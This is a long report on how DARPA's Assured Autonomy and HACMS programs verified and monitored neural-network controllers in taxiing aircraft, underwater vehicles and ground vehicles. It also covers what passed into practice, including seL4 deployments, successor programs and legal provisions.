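Another way to bring the camera into the analysis is to train a second neural network to draw what the camera would see from a given position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how Katz and colleagues did this for taxiing in 2022. Their image generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two others that account for differences between images from the same place. The generator feeds its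 images to the taxiing network, so the two together turn four numbers into a position estimate, and solvers can handle that problem.

Katz and colleagues aimed to show that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s stays within 10 m of the centreline. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and analysed them with standard tools for verifying networks. Cai and colleagues verified the same benchmark with a different method in 2025.

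These proofs do not require errors to be independent. At each step, the solver considers every image the generator can produce from the aircraft's position, so the proofs cover even a long run of misleading images. However, the guarantee holds only for the artificial camera. If the generator never produces an image of a runway intersection, the proofs do not cover the network's behaviour at one. The network is also much simpler than the one with the shadow problem. It receives 8 × 16 grey pixels, whereas the version Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed uses colour images of 360 × 200 pixels.

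Akinwande and colleagues concentrated on building a better artificial camera. Their smallest taxiing model has 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen X-Plane images more accurately than the 2022 generator, which has 2.76 million. Two of the older generator's inputs have no clear physical meaning, so it is hard to say which conditions a proof covers. The new model varies the image through physical quantities such as lighting, so those conditions can be specified as a range for each quantity.

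For taxiing, the researchers compared only the images; they tested their full proof method on a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. Of 10,000 groups of starting conditions, they proved 6,536 safe and found failures in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of graphics processor time. An earlier method left 38% of the cases undecided. The researchers acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and that they trained and tested their models on simulated images.

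The taxiing network also appears in an annual contest for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built from the 2022 generator and controller. Contestants must determine whether a set of linear formulas, plus a margin for error, correctly describes the combined network's output. Such formulas could make the aircraft's motion easier to analyse, but a correct answer does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

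### Working out what the network must guarantee

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived what any network would have to do to meet the safety requirement. They modelled the controller and the aircraft, allowed the network to produce any output, and worked backwards from the unsafe states. The result was the weakest assumption, a condition on the network's outputs that is necessary and sufficient for the modelled aircraft to stay safe.

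This amounts to a contract for the network. It concerns only the network's output, so nobody has to define what a picture of a runway looks like. It also tolerates harmless mistakes. In the simplest model, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m right of the centreline and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three of the nine possible reports are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left. The team's industrial partner used conditions like this one to help write requirements for the network.

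Proving that TaxiNet always satisfies the contract is not feasible, so the team derived a stricter version that a monitor can check using the network's reports alone. This works because the model's aircraft always moves exactly as the controller commands, so the monitor can track the true position from the starting point and the commands since then. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never becomes unsafe with this monitor.

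The guarantee applies only to the model, which is crude. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could gradually make the monitor's calculated position wrong. The aircraft also needs a safe way to stop when the monitor intervenes. In the model, the probability of an intervention approaches 100% as the run gets longer, although it rises more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Measuring confidence during operation

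In work funded by Assured Autonomy, Asaadi, Denney and Pai developed a way to estimate how far the aircraft can trust each image it receives (*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, 2019). A fixed error rate for bright or dark images does not show this. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar past cases and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction. For each new image, it predicts the network's error in metres by comparing the image with 600 others whose true error is known.

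For example, if the predicted error is zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the true error should be less than 1 m about 95% of the time. In tests on new images from familiar conditions, only 91% of errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, so errors outside that range were almost twice as common as expected.

The team trained the network on images from clear days at noon, and the Gaussian process on a mixture of clear and overcast images. The estimated uncertainty increased noticeably in fog and at 6 p.m. A sudden increase can therefore serve as a warning that neither the network nor the error estimate is reliable. But the uncertainty was also high for about the first 350 images of one run in familiar conditions, and some of the true errors there were outside the predicted range. The researchers suspected that they had included too few similar images.

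The aircraft's position matters more than the network's error on any one image. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), also funded by the program, the same researchers estimated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centreline, a limit that came from professional pilots. Their model, a dynamic Bayesian network, updates this probability at every step using the latest image, the network's outputs and the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier. It can also predict the probability a short time ahead.

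The model divides the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of which are within 2 m of the centreline. The researchers designed it to treat all nine as equally likely when the data look unfamiliar. It then gives a probability of 7/9, or 78%, that the aircraft is within the 2 m limit, even though it has no information about the aircraft's position. An alarm set to sound when this probability falls below 70% would not go off.

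Asaadi and colleagues intended such probabilities for the dynamic assurance cases that DARPA wanted. They thought the written argument for human readers should change only between missions, while software could update the probabilities during a mission and slow or stop the aircraft when they fell too low. The 2020 study calculated the probabilities for simulated taxiing at constant speed and left using them to update an assurance case for future work.

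## Checking a proof's assumptions during operation on underwater and ground vehicles

A safety proof for a vehicle with a neural network applies only while the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings match the proof's assumptions. Two university teams working on Assured Autonomy's underwater vehicle developed ways to prove that a neural controller is safe under stated assumptions, and monitors that estimate during a mission how likely those assumptions are to hold.

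### The pipeline-inspection task

The vehicle had to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor without a map of the area. Northrop Grumman led the evaluation, and researchers from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania developed the assurance tools. Neema told DARPA that missions take longer underwater, where navigation, sensing and communication all cause problems. An operator may therefore be unable to step in when something goes wrong.

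*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of Vanderbilt slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, shows two neural networks in the vehicle's software. One interprets sonar images. The other uses information about the pipe and any obstacles to choose a speed and heading, which a conventional controller follows. Taylor Johnson, who led Vanderbilt's verification work, explains that a sonar scan can be treated as a picture that arrives slowly. His team tried to prove that small disturbances in the picture would not change what the network recognises as a pipe or an obstacle.

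According to DARPA, the vehicle navigated safely with only basic guidance and completed in one mission work that would typically take several. DARPA calls the savings in time and energy significant but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the test took place at sea or in simulation.

The detailed public evidence comes from simulated vehicles. *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to follow a pipe using a camera. *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020) analyses a controller that avoids obstacles. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines a proof about pipeline tracking with monitors of the proof's assumptions.

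| Study | What the network receives | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hartsell and colleagues | images from a forward-looking camera | never hit the pipe |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | distance to an obstacle and the closest point of approach | stay more than 2 m from the obstacle's centre |
| Ruchkin and colleagues | distance and heading relative to the pipe | stay 10 to 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds |

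The networks and requirements differ, so a proof about one of these vehicles is not evidence about the others or about Northrop Grumman's own.

### Computing every state the vehicle can reach

A simulation follows one path through the closed loop of sensing, control and motion. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states at once:

1. Start with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds.
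2. Compute every sensor reading that could occur in those states.
3. Compute every command the network could give in response.
4. Compute every state the vehicle could be in one time step later.
5. Stop if any of these states is unsafe. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

If the set never touches the unsafe region, no starting state in the original set leads to a violation during the period analysed.

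Suppose a vehicle is between 14 and 16 m from a pipe and must stay at least 10 m away. Its controller is a single neuron that moves it closer by max(0, 0.2 × (distance − 15)) metres at each step. If the vehicle starts between 14 and 15 m away, the neuron outputs zero and the vehicle doesn't move. If it starts between 15 and 16 m away, it moves up to 0.2 m closer and ends up between 15 and 15.8 m away. After one step, the vehicle is between 14 and 15.8 m from the pipe.

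A cruder method might record only that the distance is 14 to 16 m and the movement 0 to 0.2 m. It would also allow for a vehicle at 14 m moving 0.2 m closer, which the controller never commands. The resulting set would be 13.8 to 16 m. This set is still valid for a proof because it contains every real possibility, but the excess can grow with each step until the set touches the unsafe region, even though no real path does.

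Vanderbilt's Neural Network Verification tool (NNV) limits this excess by using star sets. A star set has a centre, several directions, and linear limits on how far it extends along them. This lets the tool track how the command depends on the position. But each neuron can cut a set in two, as in the example, so the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

The Pennsylvania team used a different method for networks whose neurons compute a smooth curve called the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ivanov and Weimer (2018), in *Verisig*, exploited the fact that this curve solves a simple differential equation. If g(t) = σ(tx), then:

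g′(t) = x × g(t) × (1 − g(t))

At t = 0, g is 1/2, and at t = 1 it equals the neuron's output, σ(x). A tool built to analyse motion can therefore treat the neuron as another quantity that changes over a fixed time. The Verisig tool converts the whole network in this way and combines it with the vehicle model, producing a hybrid model that existing reachability tools can analyse. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues later made the method faster in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* by approximating the sigmoid with a polynomial and including the worst-case error in the calculation.

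Both the network and its input have to be fairly small. Another study, *Case Study* (2019), tested Verisig on a model racing car that steers by laser scanner. The tool could handle about 250 neurons and 40 laser rays. Extra rays require much more computation because a ray may hit different walls from different positions in the set, and the tool has to follow each combination. By comparison, the sonar images in Johnson's example have 51,200 points (100 × 512).

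### Four attempts to prove obstacle avoidance

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found the full simulator too complicated for reachability analysis, so they built a simpler version. They kept the neural controller, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and changed three other parts:

- A small neural network replaced the forward-looking sonar.
- Another network replaced the formula that converts the controller's output into a speed and a change of heading.
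- A linear model with eight internal numbers replaced the vehicle's motion and its low-level controller.

The researchers checked the motion model against a simulator run not used to build it. The predicted and simulated paths were about 0.6 m apart on average, which they consider small for a 2 m long vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s.

At each step, the team computed the networks' outputs exactly, then enclosed all the vehicle's possible states in a single larger set to keep the number of pieces manageable. The obstacle was a box with 1 m sides.

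| Starting situation | Result |
|---|---|
| the path already misses the obstacle | proved safe; the vehicle passes after 24 seconds |
| heading for the middle of the obstacle | proved safe; the vehicle passes after 30 seconds |
| heading for the obstacle from within 17 m | inconclusive; the set touches the unsafe region at 11 seconds |
| far enough away for a small early turn | proved safe; the vehicle stays at least 12 m from the centre |

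These proofs cover very small starting sets. The team let each of the eight internal numbers vary by only 0.0001 in either direction, so each proof establishes little more than a single simulation would. Covering a range of 0.1 in each of the eight numbers with sets this small would take 500⁸, or about 4 × 10²¹, proofs. Larger sets might also have worked, but the study doesn't report any.

The 2 m limit also leaves little room for errors in the model. A corner of the box is 0.71 m from its centre, and the vehicle extends about 1 m from its own centre. At the limit, the gap between the box and the vehicle could be as small as 0.29 m, which is less than the motion model's average error. The fourth scenario has a large margin, but a proof that the modelled vehicle only just stays outside the limit would not rule out a collision in the full simulator.

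### The assumptions behind the pipeline proof

Ruchkin and colleagues needed a proof whose assumptions they could monitor. Their vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered the vehicle with one command every two seconds.

The proof made assumptions of three kinds:

- **Starting state.** The vehicle's distance from the pipe and its heading are in a region from which the team has proved it safe.
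- **Motion.** The vehicle moves approximately as a linear model predicts.
- **Sensor error.** The measured heading equals the true heading plus d times the commanded turn, where d is between −0.1 and 1.5. The measured range equals the true distance divided by the cosine of the heading.

The number d represents the delay in estimating the heading during a turn. With d = 1.5, a commanded 10-degree turn makes the measured heading wrong by 15 degrees.

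To find the safe starting region, the researchers divided the possible states and model settings into small blocks. Quick simulations can eliminate clearly unsafe blocks, and a verification tool then tries to prove each remaining block safe. The assumption is that the vehicle's actual state and model settings fall within one of the blocks proved safe.

The researchers built two monitors. The region monitor keeps many estimates of the vehicle's position and heading, updates each one using the motion model, and gives more weight to those that fit the sonar readings. It outputs the share of the total weight that lies inside the proved region. If 900 of 1,000 equally weighted estimates are inside, the output is 0.9.

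The model monitor checks whether the assumed motion and sensor errors can together explain the latest four observations. This resembles the LandShark's check of observed motion, but the model monitor outputs a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no.

### Combining the monitors' confidence

A monitor's output is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that when the output is 0.9, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. The team calibrated each monitor's output on recorded data with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a two-parameter curve. They could penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution by changing the weights in this fit.

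Let A₁ and A₂ be the assumptions about the region and the model, and M₁ and M₂ the monitors' outputs. The proof shows that the vehicle is safe if both assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least P(A₁ ∧ A₂). If the assumptions are independent and the monitors perfectly calibrated, then:

P(A₁ ∧ A₂) = M₁ × M₂

Suppose both outputs are 0.9. The probability that both assumptions hold depends on how their violations are related:

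| Relationship between the violations | Probability that both assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| they never occur together | 0.80 |
| they are independent | 0.81 |
| they always occur together | 0.90 |

Whether the assumptions are independent matters little here, because two violations with a probability of 0.1 each can overlap by at most 0.1. It matters far more with many assumptions. If ten assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them hold is 0.35 if they are independent, but without independence it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

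Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But when all the assumptions must hold, a shared cause is what makes the estimate conservative. If a strong current tends to violate two assumptions at once, the true probability that both hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. A shared cause is dangerous when a vehicle needs only one of two things to work, as with the taxiing network and its monitors.

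The monitors can also both be wrong at the same time. Both use the same sonar and heading measurements, so a fault that produced plausible but false readings could keep both outputs high while both assumptions were false. Calibration on data without such faults would not reveal this weakness.

The researchers proved limits on the error of the product, under these conditions:

- M₁ is never miscalibrated by more than e₁ at any output level, and M₂ never by more than e₂.
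- For a given combined confidence, the two assumptions are independent.
- Once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence adds no information about its assumption.

If the combined confidence is x, the probability that both assumptions hold is then at least:

max(0, x − e₁) × max(0, x − e₂)

With both outputs at 0.9 and both errors at most 0.05, x is 0.81 and the guaranteed probability is 0.76², or about 0.58. Even with perfect calibration, the guarantee would be only 0.81², or about 0.66. It is much weaker than the estimate because the theorem uses little more than the fact that neither monitor's output can be lower than the product. The team therefore proposed the squared product, (M₁ × M₂)², as a more cautious alternative.

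A separate theorem limits the average calibration error of the product. It also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not make either monitor's output more variable. The limit is the larger of 4e₁e₂ and:

√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

Here Var is the variance of a monitor's output.

These limits concern the assumptions, but an operator cares about safety. A vehicle may remain safe after an assumption fails, so the combined confidence may underestimate the chance that it is safe. To limit this error, the model must account for most safe behaviour of the real vehicle, and violations of the assumptions must usually lead to danger. Overconfidence is easier to limit, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

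### How well the combined confidence predicted danger

The team tested the method in a detailed underwater simulator that Northrop Grumman had helped develop. The vehicle started 12 to 22 m from the pipe, heading towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and had to make a sharp left turn. Some starting states were outside the proved region. A fin also had a 33% chance of sticking, which would limit how fast the vehicle could turn and violate the motion model.

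The researchers recorded 194 runs and made 3,880 predictions, covering the first 20 seconds of each run. They randomly split the data 20 times, using half for calibration and half for testing each time. The table shows the average results for predicting safety.

| Method | Average calibration error | Largest overconfidence | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region monitor alone | 0.111 | 0.316 | 79.6% |
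| Model monitor alone | 0.239 | 0.317 | 65.9% |
| Product | 0.107 | 0.184 | 82.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 80.7% |
| Squared product | 0.239 | −0.044 | 82.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 82.9% |
| Bayesian method | 0.140 | 0.220 | 91.7% |

The last column shows how often a method gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method have an advantage because they learn from data on both monitors together. The product lets teams build and calibrate their monitors independently, which is closer to the idea of composing guarantees.

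Combining the monitors clearly helped, but a ranking of 82% is modest for a decision about whether to abandon a mission. The product was also overconfident by 18 percentage points in its worst range of outputs. Squaring it removed the overconfidence but produced many more false warnings. In the team's other test, a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, squaring made almost no difference, and the largest overconfidence fell only from 0.180 to 0.175.

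The theorem on average error explains little of this performance. The largest calibration errors of the two monitors were 0.41 and 0.317 for their own assumptions, so the theorem guarantees only that the product's average error is below a limit of at least 0.86, while the measured error was 0.109. The step from assumptions to safety was better supported, since the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases where the assumptions failed.

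The test suited the method well, because a vehicle close to the pipe with a stuck fin has little chance of recovering. In open water, the vehicle would probably survive many violations, and the monitors would raise more false alarms. The 3,880 predictions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would, since predictions one second apart in the same run are closely related.

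### The ALC toolchain

Engineers use Vanderbilt's Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems (ALC) toolchain to build and check vehicles with learned components. They use it to model the architecture, run simulations, train networks, apply verification tools such as NNV and assemble an assurance case. The toolchain records the data, settings and earlier networks behind each result, so engineers can trace a network back to its training data and repeat the experiment.

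Hartsell and colleagues used it to build a pipe-following vehicle. A conventional planner steered the vehicle in 24 training runs, using the pipe's true position from the simulator. The runs covered six pipe shapes, each in its original and mirrored form, with and without noise in the path. The team then trained three networks to produce the same headings from camera images alone, and tested them on a new pipe with two bends.

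The smallest network, at 3 MB, had a typical heading error of 0.44 degrees. The two larger ones, at 308 and 535 MB, had errors of 0.59 and 3.64 degrees, possibly because there was too little data to train them. These results come from one test pipe in a simulator, so the network's accuracy on a pipe half buried in sand would need separate evidence.

The team also wrote an assurance case with about 100 elements. Its main claim was that the vehicle would never hit the pipe, and it also required the vehicle to keep the pipe in view and maintain a minimum speed. *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, from the Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems, describes ReSonAte, a framework that estimates the current risk during operation from the vehicle's state, its monitors, detected faults and its surroundings. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that this approach needs data on how the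 monitors behave together, or strong assumptions that they are independent.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some of the toolchain's monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike a network's training data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, first give each image a score for how unusual it is. They tested two ways to do this:

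- **Redrawing the image.** A network called a variational autoencoder compresses the image and tries to redraw it. It usually does this worse for unfamiliar images, so the difference between the two versions serves as the score.
- **Measuring a distance.** A second type of network learns to map familiar images close to a fixed point. The score is the distance from that point.

The detector compares the score with those of familiar images that it did not train on, called the calibration set:

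p = (number of calibration images at least as unusual) / (number of calibration images)

If 20 of 2,040 calibration images are at least as unusual as the new one, p is about 0.01. One low value is weak evidence, because rare but familiar images also produce low values. The detector therefore combines N values into a single number:

M = ∫₀¹ (ε × p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε × p_N^(ε−1)) dε

Ten values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten values of 0.01 give about 180 million. The redrawing method gets its N values from several redrawn versions of one image, and the distance method gets them from the latest N images. The theory behind M requires the values to be independent when the inputs are familiar. The researchers acknowledge that successive camera images are not independent, but treat them as approximately interchangeable over a short period.

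The detectors were tested on a simulated car that had to brake for a stationary one. The car's perception network had been trained only on light rain. In 108 runs the rain stayed within the training range, and in 92 it became heavier. Across 12 settings, the detectors missed none of the 92 and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average detection delay was between 0.6 and 1.04 seconds. In one run with heavy rain, the network's distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

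These are good results, but no misses in 92 runs is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for suitable alarm thresholds and don't mention separate runs for the final test, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic. A typical delay for the redrawing method was 0.93 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 23 m. With 20 redrawn versions per image, that method also took 75 milliseconds per image, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images. The distance method took about 2 milliseconds.

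In another test, attackers painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a steering network. The distance and redrawing methods detected the attack in all 105 runs, but only 69 runs ended in a crash. In the other 36, the methods correctly flagged unfamiliar images that did not lead to a crash. A network can also make mistakes on familiar images.

Karsai and colleagues list an underwater vehicle among the systems used to evaluate the detectors and show a monitor responding when the pipe disappears from view. They report detection and false-alarm rates only for the simulated car.

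### Reachability analysis on a moving car

The Vanderbilt team also ran reachability analysis on board a small car, where it could use current information instead of assumptions fixed in advance. A large neural network steered the car from camera images. Without analysing the network, the software took its latest steering command, computed everywhere the car could go in the next short period if the command stayed the same, and switched to a slower safety controller if this area touched an obstacle.

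In the demonstration that Karsai and colleagues describe, the car collided with obstacles only when it ran without this check. The network drove at 1 m/s and the safety controller at 0.7 m/s. Over 20 runs with each of two neural controllers, the check added about 7 to 20 milliseconds of computing time on average.

This avoids the size limits of NNV and Verisig because it analyzes only the car's motion. But the check predicts only a short way ahead, and it relies on an accurate motion model and correct obstacle positions. It also doesn't show that the safety controller can always avoid a collision after taking over.

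### The Army ground vehicle

HRL Laboratories, which had also taken part in HACMS, worked with an Army research centre to demonstrate its tools on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. According to DARPA, the team used the tools to find situations in which a learned component might behave unexpectedly, then confirmed in simulation that these led to unsafe behaviour. HRL combined computer-checked safety proofs about mathematical models of the components with a monitor that measured how far the system departed from those models.

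On the real vehicle, the software had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. A learned component sorted the points from a laser scanner into "ground" and "non-ground". Labelling a rock as ground is much worse than labelling bare ground as non-ground, because the vehicle may drive into the rock, whereas the opposite mistake causes only a needless detour.

DARPA states that HRL's approach satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and performed significantly better than a baseline system. It doesn't identify the properties or the baseline, or say whether the properties limited the number of missed obstacles. It also gives no speeds, numbers of runs or error rates, and doesn't report whether the monitor ever detected a departure from the model. The demonstration shows that the tools could run on a full-sized vehicle, but the public account has too little detail to judge how much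 they contributed to the vehicle's safety.

In closely related work, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues from HRL and Carnegie Mellon University model an autonomous ground vehicle that must reach a given place with a given heading and speed (*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*). They use differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X, to define what a correct controller has to do. HRL may have used this kind of model on the MRZR, but DARPA's account doesn't identify the vehicle's controller or the theorem that applied to it.

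## What passed into practice

DARPA writes in its case study of HACMS that the program's tools have moved into government, defence and commercial use, which could mean anything from a product in daily service to a tool that mainly researchers use. HACMS led to several trials, a clause in a US law and a family of later research programs. Companies also sell products that run seL4, but seL4 is older than HACMS and it is unclear how much the program contributed to those products. Almost everything public that came out of Assured Autonomy is a research tool.

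### Trials on military systems

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how its tools could help other military programs. Fisher and colleagues list studies of small ground robots, kits that automate transport vehicles, control screens for ships' machinery, networked weapons and satellites. Every study ended with a report on which tools would be useful, but only some teams then tried the tools on part of the system. DARPA later stated that it had successfully applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but it didn't identify the satellites or say whether any flew with the new software, so these uses count as trials.

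The Army ran another trial in 2024 on a Polaris MRZR, the type of vehicle Assured Autonomy had used. This trial, however, was part of a different DARPA program, Assured Micropatching. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) report that attackers who got into the vehicle's software could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. The paper doesn't describe the attacks or specify how long the attackers had.

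Mills advises DARPA's director on behalf of the Army, and the other two also work with the agency. All three have good reason to present its tools favourably, yet they call the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". That is probably the best short description of where HACMS stood in the US military eight years after it ended.

DARPA is now trying to change that with larger trials on systems already in service. In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, for the first project of the Resilient Software Systems Capstone. Each project is planned to last about 24 months (DARPA, *Accelerating cyber resilience*, 2025), so this one should end around mid-2027. The Navy, the Army and NASA were to follow with their own projects.

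The Capstone is meant to measure how much the tools cost, how long they take to apply and how much expertise they require, which the HACMS demonstrations mostly left out. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to shorten this by finding problems earlier. However, it picked the Reaper partly because it expected few technical and cultural obstacles there, so a good result might not carry over to a program whose engineers are less willing or whose software is harder to analyse.

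A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, pays tool developers to work with defence contractors. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, attackers will assess each system before and after the developers apply their tools, as the Red Team did in HACMS. HigherGov's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025) lists a proposal deadline of 5 November 2025 and a length of 18 months, so the final reports can't arrive before May 2027. Until then, claims about military-wide effects are hard to check. For example, Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but don't explain how DARPA reached it.

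### The successor programs

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* credits the success of HACMS with leading the agency to fund follow-on programs. DARPA (2024) lists seven later programs beside it:

| Program | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) | help engineers design resistance to attack into a system |
| Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) | evaluate the evidence that certifiers receive |
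| Safe Documents (SafeDocs) | check the data that enters and leaves a system |
| Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software (V-SPELLS) | modernise large, old programs |
| Assured Micropatching (AMP) | repair software whose source code is no longer available |
| Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines (HARDEN) | help developers anticipate and limit unintended behaviour that attackers could turn to their own use |
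| Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) | let engineers without special training use formal methods |

Several of these programs respond to a limit of HACMS. The quadcopter team could rewrite its drone's software, but most military software is too old and too large to rewrite, so V-SPELLS and AMP deal with existing code. PROVERS addresses the shortage of experts and the work of repairing proofs each time the code changes.

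The closest descendant of the Air Team's work is INSPECTA, a PROVERS project led by Collins Aerospace. Its engineers describe a system as components with contracts, then use a framework called HAMR to generate code that runs on seL4. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described the current version in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The project is applying HAMR to several autonomous systems, including a mission system that Collins makes.

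HAMR also closes a gap in the HACMS method. AGREE assumed that leaf components met their contracts, and engineers had to restate those contracts by hand as properties of the code. HAMR translates a contract in the model into a contract on the code, which an automatic solver can then check the code against. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), HAMR can also turn the same contract into a test or a run-time check. If the solver can't finish a proof, engineers can still monitor the property at run time.

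Some of the original tools seem to have fallen out of use. Ivory, Tower and eChronos, which the quadcopter team used for most of its software, don't appear in the 2026 summit abstracts. Speakers there described components written in C, Rust and Pancake, a newer language designed to make verification easier. This is only indirect evidence, since someone may still use the older tools elsewhere.

In 2026 the seL4 Foundation still released new versions of CAmkES, which described the connections between components on seL4. But a company working on Army ground vehicles was moving from CAmkES to a leaner framework called Microkit. HAMR supports both frameworks. It now also accepts models in SysML v2, a general language for systems engineering, whereas earlier versions relied on AADL.

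### Products that run seL4

According to Fisher and colleagues, DARPA was convinced HACMS could succeed because seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert already existed when it planned the program. So a company that uses seL4 today may have learned of it from HACMS, or may have chosen it independently for the same reasons DARPA did.

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* separates commercial products from research and demonstrations, and places the HACMS helicopter and quadcopter among the demonstrations. Combined with the 2026 summit abstracts, it gives the following picture:

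| Organisation | What runs on seL4, or helps build for it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| MEP | voice system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to speak to pilots and captains | commercial product |
| Kry10 | operating system for connected devices | commercial product |
| DornerWorks | graphical tool for building systems of virtual machines | commercial product |
| Neutrality | software that separates customers' workloads in data centres | in development |
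| MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory | satellite software | platform built, with work under way to make adoption easier |
| ABB | protection and control equipment for energy and transport | evaluation |
| DornerWorks | Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into buildings | demonstration |
| Trusted Science and Technology | software for Army ground vehicles | proof of concept |

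The foundation exists to promote seL4 and depends on users to report what they do, so the list isn't a neutral survey. It could also be incomplete, because some users can't discuss their products. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which began studying the kernel in 2016, offered to describe several real deployments at the 2026 summit.

Cars could become the largest use. In 2023 the Chinese carmaker NIO presented SkyOS, a vehicle operating system based on seL4. Brecknell reported in *NIO announces seL4-based SkyOS operating system* that NIO planned to sell cars with it the following year. The foundation's list of uses now includes a photograph of a car from NIO's Onvo brand, and NIO showed a SkyOS "product line" at the 2026 summit. This suggests the plan went ahead, but neither source states how many cars run the software or which of their functions depend on it.

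The satellite project uses the approach Boeing used on the Little Bird. DornerWorks is writing software that would let an operator put all of a satellite's existing programs into one virtual machine, then move them out one at a time as engineers harden them. The satellite would work at every stage, so the operator could launch it without waiting for a complete rewrite.

The kernel's security proofs now also extend to virtual machines, which the helicopter used. In 2018 the version of seL4 with hardware support for virtual machines had only a proof of functional correctness. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors with funding from the NCSC (Proofcraft, 2026). These proofs cover the virtual processors that run guest systems such as Linux. Work had only just begun on a proof of how the system starts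 up on 64-bit Arm.

Real-time use took longer still. Late in HACMS, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with extensions for urgent tasks. In June 2026, Proofcraft finished proving the correctness of a later configuration with the same purpose, but only for RISC-V processors. It will now adapt the proof to Arm as part of PROVERS, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

Later in 2026, the foundation released a version of seL4 that fixed security problems in code the proofs do not cover. Some of this code was in unverified configurations, and some was in the unproved parts of verified ones. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of the problems. The proofs therefore didn't fail, but a verified kernel can still need security updates.

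### Laws and standards

The clearest legal result of HACMS is a clause in the US defence authorisation act for 2019. Section 1657(c)(3) required the Department of Defense to study formal languages and other methods developed under programs such as HACMS, but did not oblige anyone to buy or build verified software. Kathleen Fisher, in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, attributes the clause to the program's success.

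Fisher and her fellow managers had hoped that military agencies would demand proofs of correctness in their contracts, so that companies would learn to supply them and then use those skills for products such as insulin pumps. In 2025 an Army general quoted by Mills and colleagues was still arguing that formal methods should be introduced at the requirements stage, which suggests that such demands had not become routine.

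A European standard may have a more direct effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with software and will apply in full from December 2027. Manufacturers who follow an official "harmonised" standard can presume that their product complies. June Andronick, who helped develop the seL4 proofs, submitted three additions to the draft standard for operating systems. The additions list formal verification as a way to establish that a system works correctly, prevents unauthorised changes and keeps data confidential.

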